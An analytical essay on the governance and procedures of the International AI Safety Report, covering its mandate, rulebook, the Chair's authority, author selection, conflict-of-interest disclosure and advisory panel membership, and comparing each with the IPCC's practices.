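# How the International AI Safety Report is produced, and how its procedures compare with the IPCC's

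## What the report is and how its procedures can be judged

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what such systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. Its writers summarise existing research for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate science. They run no experiments of their own and recommend no policies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, has chaired the work from the beginning. Two full editions have come out, in January 2025 and February 2026, along with an interim report and two shorter updates.

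Most of the Report's intended readers cannot check its contents. An official who reads that an AI model might help a novice build a biological weapon has neither the laboratory nor the training to test this claim, and so has to judge it by who wrote it and what process it went through before publication. The procedure is therefore worth studying apart from the findings.

### The mandate from Bletchley Park

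The Report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the countries present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of "frontier AI", roughly the most capable models of the day. On the second day, the UK government set out the Report's terms in a statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). According to the statement, the EU and 29 countries, including China and the United States, had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report.

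The early plan already contained much of the later design. The report would synthesise existing research, keep to a narrow scope and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. A panel of country representatives would advise, the UK would supply the administrative staff (the secretariat), and the report would come out before the next summit. The working title, "State of the Science", lasted a few months. By February 2024 the project was called the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, and it took its present name with the first full edition.

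The Report's founding was fairly informal, with no treaty or UN resolution behind it. The UK issued the statement as chair of the summit, so the written record is the host's account of what the participating countries had agreed. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries "welcomed" a British initiative. A British ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, commissioned Bengio.

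The summits went on to set its calendar, as the table shows.

| Edition | Date | Contributing experts | Summit it was meant to inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 75 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 100 | Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | 42 named, plus the advisory panel | None of its own |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 37 named, plus the advisory panel | None of its own |
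| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 | India, February 2026 |

A Key Update is a short report on one theme, issued between full editions. In AAP's press release *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio called the first one "a bridge" to the full report due before the Indian summit.

The headcounts deserve some caution. The figure of 75 comes from the interim report, as quoted in the LessWrong forum post *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the first full edition as "written by 100 AI experts", while *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, gives 96. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count over 100 experts who guided the work but a writing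 team of just over 30. Their contributor pages name 60 people as chair, writers or advisers. Adding one panel member for each of the 29 nations and three international bodies that nominated someone, a number that Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) confirm in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, brings the total to 92. The figure of over 100 presumably also includes some reviewers or administrative staff. It fairly reflects how widely the organisers consulted but overstates how many people wrote the text.

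### The rulebook and its missing revision

On 1 February 2024, the UK government published the rules for producing the report in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), subtitled "principles and procedures" and here called the rulebook. According to the government, the Chair and the advisory panel agreed the rules. The interim report came out fifteen weeks later. Publishing the rules before there is a text to defend makes it harder for organisers to fit the rules to the text afterwards.

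The rulebook has only 33 numbered paragraphs. The first two set the objectives. The next nine set out principles: an open process, a breadth of expert views, transparency about sources and contributors' interests, a clear statement of where experts agree and disagree, and neutrality on policy. Paragraphs 12 to 15, on timing, schedule the interim report for the second quarter of 2024 and the full report for the fourth. The organisers met the first deadline and missed the second by four weeks. Paragraphs 16 to 30 assign roles and give the Chair the final say. The last three, under the heading "Procedures", deal only with what happens when members of the advisory panel disagree.

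Many of the principles state an aim without saying how to meet it. For example, paragraph 7 says reports should be transparent about contributors' interests, but no paragraph provides a disclosure form, sets a deadline, or assigns anyone to check the answers. The principles contain few firm obligations. The panel should meet at least twice for each report (paragraph 24), the organisers will publish contributors' names (paragraph 20), and panel members will see a near-final version (paragraph 33). The principles do not cover review by outside experts or the correction of mistakes after publication.

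The principles and procedures seem to have been intended as provisional. Under paragraph 14, they "should be reviewed and updated ahead of publication of further reports". Paragraph 15 limits everything below it to "the first two iterations of the first report", meaning the interim report of 2024 and the full report of January 2025. On a literal reading, the sections on who decides and on disputes expired before the first Key Update.

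No revised version of the rulebook has been found. The rulebook is on a UK government web page, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), which has a log of changes. As of October 2025 the log had two entries, one for first publication and one for a new list of panel members on 4 July 2025. The Report has since moved to its own website, so a revision may have been published only there. But Bengio and colleagues do not mention any rulebook in the account of their process at the front of the 2026 edition.

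The organisers have probably continued to follow the 2024 rules. The Report still has a Chair, a writing group, senior advisers, a panel and a secretariat, and in 2025 the government page still presented the rules as the way the Report "will ensure" openness. But practice has changed. For example, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a nominee on the panel, although paragraph 23 provides only for the Bletchley participants and the UN. That change seems harmless, but without an updated text an outsider cannot tell whether a rule has changed or is not being followed.

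### Why the IPCC is the comparison

The IPCC is the UN body that assesses research on climate change. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, the UN General Assembly endorsed it the same year, and its members are governments. Like the Report, it does no original research and prescribes no policy. Scientists review the published literature in cycles of several years and send their drafts to experts and governments for comment. Government delegates then go through the Summary for Policymakers with the authors and approve it line by line. Over more than three decades, the IPCC has written these procedures down in detail and revised them in response to criticism, which is why people who design international assessments of other subjects tend to start from it. Those behind the Report also invite the comparison, as Mila announced the first full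 edition as "inspired by" the IPCC's work. But the IPCC started 35 years earlier and studies a subject that changes far more slowly, so a gap between the two is not necessarily a fault in the Report. Some of the IPCC's practices would be hard to follow at the pace of AI.

### What good procedure is evidence of

People who cannot evaluate information themselves judge it "by proxy" (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*). They look at how the experts worked, who took part and which organisations were involved. A credibility marker is one such proxy. It is a feature of procedure that gives outsiders a reason to trust an assessment they cannot check.

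Cash and colleagues think an assessment needs to be credible, salient and legitimate. Information is credible to someone who believes it meets scientific standards. It is salient if it bears on a decision that person faces and arrives in time. It is legitimate if the person thinks the process was fair and considered the interests and concerns of everyone affected. A serious shortfall in any one of these can make the whole assessment fail. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience because its main audience, the parties to the UN biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions its scientists had asked and largely ignored the findings. The early IPCC had problems with legitimacy when participants from developing countries objected to how few of their scientists were involved. Strengthening one quality can also weaken another. Scientists who keep away from politicians may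 gain credibility but become less aware of what the politicians need to know.

The argument is better known from a journal article published the following year, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), which drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. The cases in the 2002 paper are about water management, farm research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, so applying the scheme to AI is an argument by analogy. A more basic limit is that the research explains why decision makers use some information and ignore the rest, not whether the information is true. An assessment could therefore be wrong even if every government considered it credible, salient and legitimate.

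Review can make a report more accurate by filtering out mistakes. A mistaken claim gets into print only if everyone who reads the draft misses it or lets it pass. Suppose, for illustration, that three independent rounds of review each catch half of the mistakes that reach them. Then ½ × ½ × ½, or one mistake in eight, survives. This result depends heavily on the rounds being independent. If all the reviewers come from the same few laboratories and trust the same faulty test, the second and third rounds will catch very little that the first one missed, and the share that survives stays close to a half. This is one reason, apart from fairness, to want a broad range of contributors.

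Even good procedures have limits. Reviewers cannot catch an error that the whole field shares. They may also remove correct claims that have little support so far, which are common in a young field. And a claim can pass every check and then go out of date. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in the first Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* that significant changes in AI can happen within months, sometimes weeks. Good procedure is therefore evidence that someone looked for errors and removed the ones they found. It makes the findings more likely to be sound but doesn't prove them, and findings can still be correct when a procedure is missing.

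### Nine markers

Each marker below is assessed on whether a rule exists and whether the organisers followed it, because a rule that nobody follows filters nothing out.

1. Published rules. With these in hand, outsiders can compare what the organisers did with what they had promised.
2. Rule-governed choice of authors, with declared interests. Whoever picks the writers has a large influence on the result, and a reader will want to know whether any of them stands to gain from a particular finding. Paragraphs 7 and 18 of the rulebook touch on this.
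3. Breadth of countries. Governments are slow to accept an assessment made entirely by other people's experts, and wide participation also makes shared blind spots less likely.
4. An agreed scope. It is possible to mislead by omission without writing a single false sentence, so it matters who decides what the assessment leaves out.
5. Standards for sources and review. Much AI research appears without peer review, some of it from the companies whose products are under study. Paragraph 9 accepts sources that are not peer-reviewed, provided they are of high quality.
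6. A clear statement of certainty and dissent. Readers need to be able to tell a settled finding from a guess, and to see where experts disagree and why (paragraphs 8 and 33).
7. Government approval. At the IPCC, governments put their names to the summary. The rulebook has no such step.
8. Updating and correction, meaning a way to replace what has gone stale and to repair what was wrong from the start.
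9. A standing institution, with a home and a budget that do not depend on the goodwill of one government or the energy of one chair.

Unlike the other procedures, government approval can count for or against an assessment, depending on who is judging. A ministry that has agreed a text word by word will find it hard to disown later, but a sceptic will see the same session as the point where politics got into the science. Cash and colleagues describe this tension, in which involving decision makers can make an assessment more relevant to them but less believable to others. The UK government presented the first full report's independence as a strength, giving the assurance that "there was no industry or government influence over the content".

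## Who decides: the chair, the writers and the secretariat

### The Chair's powers

The Chair, not governments or companies, controls the Report for most purposes. Paragraphs 16 and 17 of the rulebook give him "ultimate responsibility" for the Report and the final decision on its scope, writers and content, including the wording of the final version. He also appoints the senior advisers (paragraph 19). The advisory panel comments on drafts but cannot outvote him.

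The rulebook has no provision for choosing a Chair, limiting his term or removing him. The UK government picked Bengio in 2023 and announced in early 2025 that he would stay on for that year. He was still Chair when the second full edition came out in February 2026. The IPCC spreads these powers more widely. Its member governments elect the Chair and the rest of the Bureau, the committee of scientists that runs the assessment, while authors are mainly responsible for drafting. Each chapter's lead authors are collectively responsible for its contents, according to the IPCC's factsheet on author selection (IPCC, 2024).

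A Chair with the final say can settle arguments quickly, which matters when a team has only weeks to write, as it did in 2024. But the whole Report then depends on one person's judgement and reputation.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the division of power differently, writing that, under the Chair's leadership, the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content. If this describes how the team settles internal disagreements, it contradicts paragraph 17, because a group does not have full discretion over a text if one member can overrule the others. They probably meant that no ministry or company could make the team change a sentence, since the phrase appears under the label "Independence" and the disclaimer a few pages earlier still gives the Chair ultimate responsibility.

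It is not public whether Bengio has ever overruled a writer. A writer he overruled would have few options, since only panel members have the right to have their differing views noted in the Report (paragraph 33). The writer could resign, or point to the disclaimer that the Report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. The disclaimer also covers the Chair, which is odd because he has authority over every word. Presumably this is because his job is to summarise the research whether or not he agrees with it.

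Bengio has at least once commented separately from the team. Shortly after the team finished writing the first full edition in December 2024, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model. Bengio discussed them in a "Chair's note", written partly in the first person, which appears before the main text.

### Choosing the writers

Under the rulebook, the Chair should choose writers "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise" (paragraph 18). The secretariat recruits them and advises him on the mix (paragraph 27). There is no nomination round and no target for region, gender or discipline.

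Bengio's institute, Mila, advertised for writers for the interim report on 16 February 2024, two weeks after the rulebook came out. Its *Call for applications* (Mila, 2024) offered co-authorship and one to two weeks of paid full-time work in March to people who would draft one or more sections and revise them after comments. Applicants had to be close to finishing a PhD, or have equivalent experience, and to know one of four areas well: misuse, systemic risks, the evaluation of frontier capabilities, or risk management. They also had to come from academia or civil society, and employees of commercial companies were not eligible.

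The account of the process at the front of the 2026 edition does not explain how Bengio chose the edition's 33 writers. According to the lists of names, 13 of them had also written for the 2025 edition, and 23 of the 24 senior advisers had advised on it.

The IPCC's selection process takes longer and is better documented. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and each nominee supplies a CV of up to four pages. According to the IPCC, every member of the Bureau then marks first and second preferences. Support staff use these to draft a list, weighing expertise, range of views, region, gender and the mix of newcomers and people with IPCC experience. The Bureau comments on the list, approves the final version and reports to member governments on how it made the selection. For the current seventh assessment, the IPCC selected 664 of 3,771 nominees, about 18%. Just over half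 of those selected come from developing countries and countries with economies in transition.

However, an expert normally needs the backing of a government contact point or an observer organisation to be considered for the IPCC, and this backing is easier to get in some countries than in others. The Bureau can also add people it knows from their publications. Mila's notice was more open in this respect, since anyone with the right background could answer it.

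The IPCC allows company experts to be authors and relies on disclosure and a balanced team to limit the influence of their interests, whereas Mila excluded them from the writing. Exclusion is easier to enforce, but the people with the most direct knowledge of the leading AI systems then take part only as reviewers.

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) presents the IPCC's selection of authors as a model. Rishi Bommasani is a Stanford researcher who has written for the interim report and both full editions. He argues that nobody yet builds scientific consensus on AI policy and that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should do so, while the Report keeps to summarising evidence. As he describes it, the IPCC issues a broad call for nominations with standard paperwork, and experts then choose authors, balancing topic, region, gender, institution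 and discipline. In his view, this gives strong assurance that the scientists are competent and the process is inclusive. He also thinks governments' part in selecting experts adds credibility, but the Report's organisers have kept governments out of the choice of writers.

But none of the pilots Bommasani proposes includes a nomination round. His standing working group would draw on "leaders in the community" and researchers who work on AI policy, but he does not say who would pick them. The paper is therefore better evidence that one of the Report's writers admires the IPCC's method than that the method would work for AI.

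### Who wrote the 2026 edition

Sören Mindermann was the scientific lead of the 2025 edition and Daniel Privitera the lead writer, with a single group of 28 writers below them. The 2026 team had more layers, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Below them were three chapter leads, presumably one for each of the three chapters, then four core writers and a writing group of 24. Mindermann and Privitera advised Bengio during planning, from February to July 2025, and then became consultants to the team.

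The table sorts the 33 writers by the employer that the edition gives for them.

| Layer | University or academic institute | AI safety or policy organisation | Government-linked body | Independent | AI company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead writers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Chapter leads | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Core writers | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Writing group | 11 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
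| All writers | 16 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 33 |

Some of these placements are a matter of judgement. The academic column includes people at Mila and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen as well as 14 at universities. The government-linked bodies are Inria (the French national institute for computer science), the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for AI) and the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (a British research funder). The policy organisations range from general think tanks such as Demos to groups that work only on AI risk, such as SaferAI and Apollo Research.

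Some of the writers are early in their careers. For example, Stephen Casper, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the section on technical safeguards, according to CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026). This is less of a weakness in AI than it would be in an older science, because junior researchers do much of the leading research. The senior advisers, 17 of whom are at universities, bring experience and review a consolidated draft. They include Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University.

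Of the 31 writers with a named employer, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing appears to work for an organisation based outside Europe and North America. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) found that 42% of the IPCC's new authors work at institutions in the global south. The Report's senior advisers are more geographically diverse than its writers, with four at universities in Brazil, Chile and China, but they do not draft the text.

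A reader might also suspect that the writers' opinions are skewed. More than a third of them work for AI safety or policy organisations, and people who choose to study severe risks probably find them more plausible than the average AI researcher does. The IPCC (2024) calls a strongly held view a "bias" in its conflict-of-interest policy, treats it as normal among experts, and addresses it by putting people with different views on the same team.

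Bengio has done this to some extent. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is a senior adviser, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor is in the writing group. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change society gradually, over decades, and doubt scenarios in which people lose control of superintelligent machines. Both also contributed to the 2025 edition of the report, according to Princeton's school of public affairs. Their return suggests that they found the process tolerable. But Kapoor is one of 24 people in the lowest of the four writing layers and Narayanan is one of 24 advisers, and a list of names doesn't show how much of the text either of them changed.

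The Chair is not neutral in this debate. He was first author of a 2024 *Science* article, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", whose co-authors included Hinton, Yao and two other 2026 senior advisers.

### The secretariat and independence from the UK

The secretariat's formal duties are administrative, but paragraphs 26 to 30 give it a role in most stages of the work. It keeps the project on schedule, recruits the writers and forms the advisory panel. It also collates the panel's comments, coordinates the edits that follow, and advises the Chair "in all their duties", including on how to make the text suitable for policymakers.

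Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat work for the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The other five are at Mila, up from one named person on the interim report and two in 2025. At least one of the five works directly for the Chair, since Mila's *Cassidy MacNeil* page describes her as operations lead of Bengio's office.

The UK has other ties to the Report. The address for enquiries is at the ministry, whose chief scientific adviser was the British nominee on the advisory panel in 2025. The interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, thanks the secretariat's host institute for its comments.

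The Crown also owns the copyright. Paragraph 21 covered only the first two publications, but the 2026 edition is "Crown owned" as well. Owning the finished text does not in itself give the government power over drafts. It also gives the government little control over the finished text in practice, because the text is published under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and republish it if they credit the source.

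The British government pays for much of the work and staffs it, so the Report is independent of the UK only in the narrow sense that the government has no right to decide its conclusions. Bengio wrote in his forewords to the interim report and the 2025 edition that it had been important to him that the UK agreed the scientists should have "complete independence". He did not give the terms of that agreement, and his 2026 foreword omits the sentence, though that edition has its own short statement on independence. No paragraph of the rulebook requires British sign-off, which supports his account.

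Influence could still come through the staff. Officials who sort the panel's comments can affect which objections the writers take seriously, and advice about what suits a policy audience can turn into advice about what to emphasize. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but an outsider could not easily tell and has to rely on the word of Bengio and the UK government. Bengio's standing probably offers the best protection, because the Report would lose most of its value to the UK if he publicly complained of interference.

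### What contributors have declared

To meet paragraph 7, on contributors' interests, the organisers publish little more than a list of names and employers, with notes in a few cases where someone changed jobs. For example, the 2025 edition records that Pascale Fung served as a senior adviser before she joined Meta. None of the three main publications lists a section on interests in its table of contents, and the contributor pages give no information about research funding, consulting work, shareholdings or board seats. Bengio's staff may have collected these details privately, but that would not amount to transparency. Ordinary AI papers often include more disclosure. At the end of his NeurIPS paper, for example, Bommasani names the fellowship that funded him.

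The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for more than two decades. In March 2010, after disputes over its impartiality and errors in its reports, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to review its procedures. The council recommended a rigorous policy for everyone directly involved in preparing reports. A background paper by the IPCC (2011) notes that such policies were then uncommon in international assessments, and that neither the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment nor the Global Biodiversity Assessment had one. The IPCC adopted its policy in May 2011 and, six months later, detailed rules for applying it.

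Under this policy, a conflict of interest is a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or create an unfair advantage for any person or organisation. Before they start work, lead authors, review editors and the professional staff of the units that support them fill in a form about their employment, consulting, research funding, investments, patents, expert testimony and board memberships. The Bureau of the relevant working group evaluates the authors' forms, and nobody may take part without complying. Someone with a conflict can, for instance, sell the investment that causes it or withdraw from the discussions it affects. In exceptional cases a central committee may let an author with an unresolved conflict continue because the author's contribution is unique, but the committee must then publish the conflict and the reasons for its decision.

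The policy does not cover past interests or the hundreds of contributing authors who supply material to the chapters, and the committee consists mainly of the IPCC's own elected leaders. The forms are confidential, so readers of IPCC reports, like readers of the Report, cannot look up an author's investments. But readers of IPCC reports do know that someone asked the authors covered by the policy about their interests and had the power to act on the answers.

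Several of the Report's contributors, including the Chair, would have had something to disclose on such a form. The 2026 edition lists Bengio's affiliations as the Université de Montréal, LawZero and Mila, but doesn't explain what the last two are. Mila is his own institute, and it employs one of the core writers and part of the secretariat. LawZero is a non-profit he founded in June 2025, during the planning of the second edition, and he is its co-president and scientific director. It is developing an AI system that would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own and could serve as a guardrail for other systems. By August 2025, LawZero had raised more than $35 million from philanthropists. About two weeks after the 2026 edition came out, *The Globe and Mail* reported on a letter of intent between LawZero and the Canadian government, which planned to add public money. Bengio also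 has a post at the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

A report that finds existing safeguards weak helps the case for funding LawZero. It is debatable whether this counts as a conflict of interest under the IPCC's policy, which requires that a person could secure "a direct and material gain" from the outcome. Bengio was also worried about AI risk before LawZero existed. But an IPCC author in his position would have had to declare the role, and a committee could have asked him to leave the passages on technical safeguards to someone else.

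The writers' ties are smaller and exist mostly because the field is small. The 2026 edition lists Clare as "Independent", but the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has listed him as an affiliate. It has also listed Malcolm Murray, a chapter lead, and Elizabeth Seger, a member of the writing group, as affiliates. GovAI employs another writer, Sam Manning, and reviewed the draft. In all, five of the edition's civil society reviewers were organisations that employ its writers. The InterAcademy Council had suggested checking for a similar problem at the IPCC, that of an author or review editor reviewing the work of an immediate employer.

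Writers also cite their own employers. The chart in the 2025 Chair's note draws partly on data from Epoch AI, a research group where two of that edition's writers worked. Under the US National Academy of Sciences standard, which the IPCC studied when it wrote its policy, this is acceptable if the work is only part of the wider evidence, but it is a conflict of interest if the review's main purpose is to judge that work. Using the Epoch AI data is clearly acceptable by this standard, and a line of disclosure beside the chart would have satisfied paragraph 7.

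## The advisory panel nominated by countries

Bengio chooses the writers and senior advisers, but each participating country, the EU, the OECD and the UN name one member each to the Expert Advisory Panel. In January 2025, 33 of the 96 experts whom Bengio and colleagues counted as contributors were panel members. Under the rulebook, the panel is the only way for a government to add a person of its choice to the process.

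### How members get their seats

Under paragraph 23 of the UK government's rulebook, each nation present at the Bletchley summit nominates a representative, and the UN nominates one more. The paragraph gives a total of 31, not counting the UN's. That figure must include the EU's representative, because the UK government's press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, published the same day, announced a panel of 32 from 30 countries, the EU and the UN.

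The press release and the government's July 2025 membership list describe the 30 countries as those the UK invited to the Bletchley summit, rather than those that attended. Either way, the guest list for that two-day summit in 2023 determined which countries had a seat on the panel for every edition since.

The rules contain no test of expertise for nominees. They do not require a qualification, a publication record or a CV, and they give the Chair no power to reject a nominee. The secretariat leads the formation of the panel "by working closely with the appropriate nations" (paragraph 28), so its staff may suggest what kind of person would be useful, but ministries do not have to follow those suggestions.

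The job titles in the July 2025 list suggest that governments have used this freedom in different ways. India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Türkiye's nominee, Ahmet Halit Hatip, is the industry ministry's director general for the EU and foreign relations, and the American nominee at the time, Abby Warren, was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. A job title is weak evidence of what someone knows, and a government lawyer who works on AI may understand parts of the subject better than most computer scientists. But the rules would not have excluded a nominee who knew nothing about AI.

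Governments also nominate many IPCC authors, but the IPCC Bureau rejects most nominees. Nominees to the Report's panel join it without further selection.

Governments can also nominate company employees to the panel, although Mila barred them from writing the interim report. Japan's member, Hiroaki Kitano, is Sony's chief technology officer. The different treatment is defensible because reviewers have less influence than writers, but the rulebook does not explain it.

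### What the panel does

The panel starts work on an edition before it is drafted. For the interim report, members helped shape the scope and later commented on the full text, according to Bengio's foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Bengio chairs the panel's meetings, and the rulebook calls for at least two per report. The secretariat collates members' comments on the drafts.

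For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts before the panel saw anything. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. Bengio and colleagues write that the team considered all this feedback and used it "where appropriate". At that stage, a government's nominee had much the same standing as a reviewer from Microsoft or the Mozilla Foundation. The rulebook also gives panel members meetings with Bengio, a look at the near-final version and the right to have their dissent noted.

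The edition's account of its process does not include the number of panel meetings or who attended them, so readers cannot tell whether the organisers held the minimum of two. The panel was also incomplete in July 2025, the last month of the planning phase for the second edition, when the seats of Australia and the Philippines were marked "Awaiting nomination". Both countries filled their seats before publication, but their new members probably arrived too late to say much about what the edition should cover.

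The organisers now describe a smaller role for the panel than they did at first. In the press release of February 2024, the UK government expected the panel to help "build a broad consensus" on AI safety research, and Bengio said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration "will all have a hand in its writing". The first Key Update, published in October 2025, states that the panel "provided technical feedback only". The second Key Update, a month later, and the 2026 edition repeat the phrase.

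They have not explained the change. In all three places, the next sentence states that neither the Report nor its panel endorses any policy or regulatory approach, which suggests that the aim was to reassure people. With the new phrase, a government can let its nominee comment without seeming to endorse the findings, and sceptical readers learn that nominees did not negotiate the conclusions. The phrase may not have changed the work, since the panel could only ever advise.

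The description "technical feedback only" fits poorly with the panel's role in setting the report's scope. Whether a report on AI safety should cover copyright, for example, is not a technical question. Either the panel no longer advises on scope or that description is not quite accurate. In his 2026 foreword, Bengio attributes that year's narrower scope to "extensive consultation" but does not name the people consulted.

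### The 33 members in January 2025

The first full edition gives an affiliation for every member of the panel. The table sorts them by employer.

| Employer | Members | Nominated by a country | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government or international organisation | 17 | 14 | Denise Wong (Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority), Juha Heikkilä (European AI Office) |
| Research institute, research funder or advisory body | 8 | 8 | Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences), Ciarán Seoighe (Research Ireland) |
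| University | 5 | 5 | Raquel Pezoa Rivera (Federico Santa María Technical University, Chile), Kyoung Mu Lee (Seoul National University) |
| Company | 3 | 3 | Hiroaki Kitano (Sony), Dominic Ligot (CirroLytix, Philippines) |
| Total | 33 | 30 | |

The second row is the most loosely defined. Most of the bodies in it are public, but it also includes KORIKA, an Indonesian organisation that links AI research with industry, and ELLIS Alicante, a Spanish research foundation. Ziv Katzir of the Israel Innovation Authority could also fit there, but he counts here as an official because he heads a national plan for AI infrastructure at a state agency. Moving a few people between rows would still leave officials with about half the seats and university academics with about a sixth. These proportions are nearly reversed among the 2026 edition's writers.

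The officials do quite different jobs. Mona Nemer is Canada's chief science adviser, and Guillaume Avrin coordinated France's national AI policy. Heikkilä works for the body that supervises general-purpose AI models under EU law, which means it regulates the companies whose products the Report assesses.

Members also move between these categories. Italy's Andrea Monti was listed under a university in the interim report and, eight months later, as a legal expert to an undersecretary of state. Australia's Bronwyn Fox moved from the national science agency, CSIRO, to the University of New South Wales and stayed on the panel.

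### Whether members speak for states

The organisers describe the panel's members as both national representatives and independent experts. In the rulebook the members are "nominated representatives" of nations, and the Australian government calls Liming Zhu, who took over the country's seat for the 2026 edition, "Australia's representative". According to the UK's July 2025 list, members will also "share and promote" the findings in their own countries, which is closer to a diplomat's job than a reviewer's. Yet the executive summary of the 2026 edition credits "over 100 independent experts" with guiding the work, a figure that includes the nominees. It is hard to see how a civil servant nominated by a minister is independent of that minister's government.

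In January 2025, 16 of the 30 countries' nominees were not serving officials, and a professor in São Paulo or Madras does not normally speak for a foreign ministry. The Report's disclaimer also states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so a nominee who is content with a draft does not commit any government to it.

The panel is probably best seen as a group of people whom governments trust, some of whom can also speak for those governments. Each government therefore has someone who knows how the Report was produced and can explain it to ministers, which helps with what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy. The panel is less useful for scientific quality control, because the group was not chosen to cover the Report's fields. The senior advisers, whom Bengio picked for their expertise, are better placed to check the science.

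The mixture of academics and officials also makes comments harder to interpret. An academic's objection that a passage exaggerates the risks of openly released models is an opinion about the evidence, but the same objection from an official whose government promotes such models may be a policy position in technical language. The rulebook does not require members to state in which capacity they are commenting. The IPCC separates the roles more clearly, because its government delegates and its authors are different groups.

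The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed giving a similar body more power. It recommended that the UN's scientific panel on AI have an Advisory Council that could revise the wording of reports, by a two-thirds vote on each amendment, and would approve the final text. The stated reason was to encourage "political buy-in". Countries nominate the members of the Report's panel, like those of a political body, but the panel's powers are closer to those of a scientific one. Governments therefore have less reason to feel bound by the Report, but also less opportunity to distort it.

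### Changes in membership

The OECD had no member on the first panel but had one by January 2025, which raised the total from 32 to 33. The OECD does its own research on AI, and the 2026 edition uses some of it for its scenarios and forecasts.

Of the 33 members in January 2025, 25 were still on the panel in February 2026, according to the list of names that Bengio and colleagues published with the second edition. Seven nominating bodies had replaced their members: Australia, France, Ireland, Kenya, the OECD, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates. The United States no longer had a member, which left 32 nominating bodies, 29 of them countries. This continuity was helpful because most members had already advised on a full edition and knew what kind of comment the writers could use.

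Paragraph 25 provides for a review of the panel's membership after each AI safety summit. No country joined after the Seoul or Paris summits.

### How much of the world the panel covers

| Region | Countries on the 2026 panel | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 9 |
| East, South and Southeast Asia | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | 7 |
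| Middle East, with Türkiye | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 4 |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 3 |
| Latin America | Brazil, Chile, Mexico | 3 |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand | 2 |
| North America | Canada | 1 |

The panel is much more international than the writers, almost all of whom work in Europe or North America. Nineteen of its 29 countries are in Asia, the Middle East, Africa, Latin America or Oceania, and together the 29 have more than half of the world's population. China has had the same member, Yi Zeng, from the start, which has some value when China and the United States cooperate on little else in AI.

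The countries missing from the panel are mostly smaller and poorer ones. Africa has 54 UN member states but only three seats. No country in North Africa, southern Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands has one. Six EU members have seats of their own, and the other 21 are represented only by the EU's nominee. Some larger states are also missing, including Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Egypt and South Africa. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, the 40 experts on the UN's own panel include nationals of all five, and of at least eight African countries in total.

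The IPCC has 195 member states, compared with the Report's 29. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part, and the IPCC describes participation as "voluntary, free and open". But nearly half of the members did not attend the IPCC's session in Bangkok in March 2026. Representatives of 106 member countries came, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on UN environmental talks.

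The figure of 195 also still includes the United States, although President Trump announced in January 2026 that the country would withdraw. E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* reported that the administration had by then already kept a delegation from attending a session, stopped its funding and nominated no authors. A fairer comparison is therefore between 29 countries and more than a hundred.

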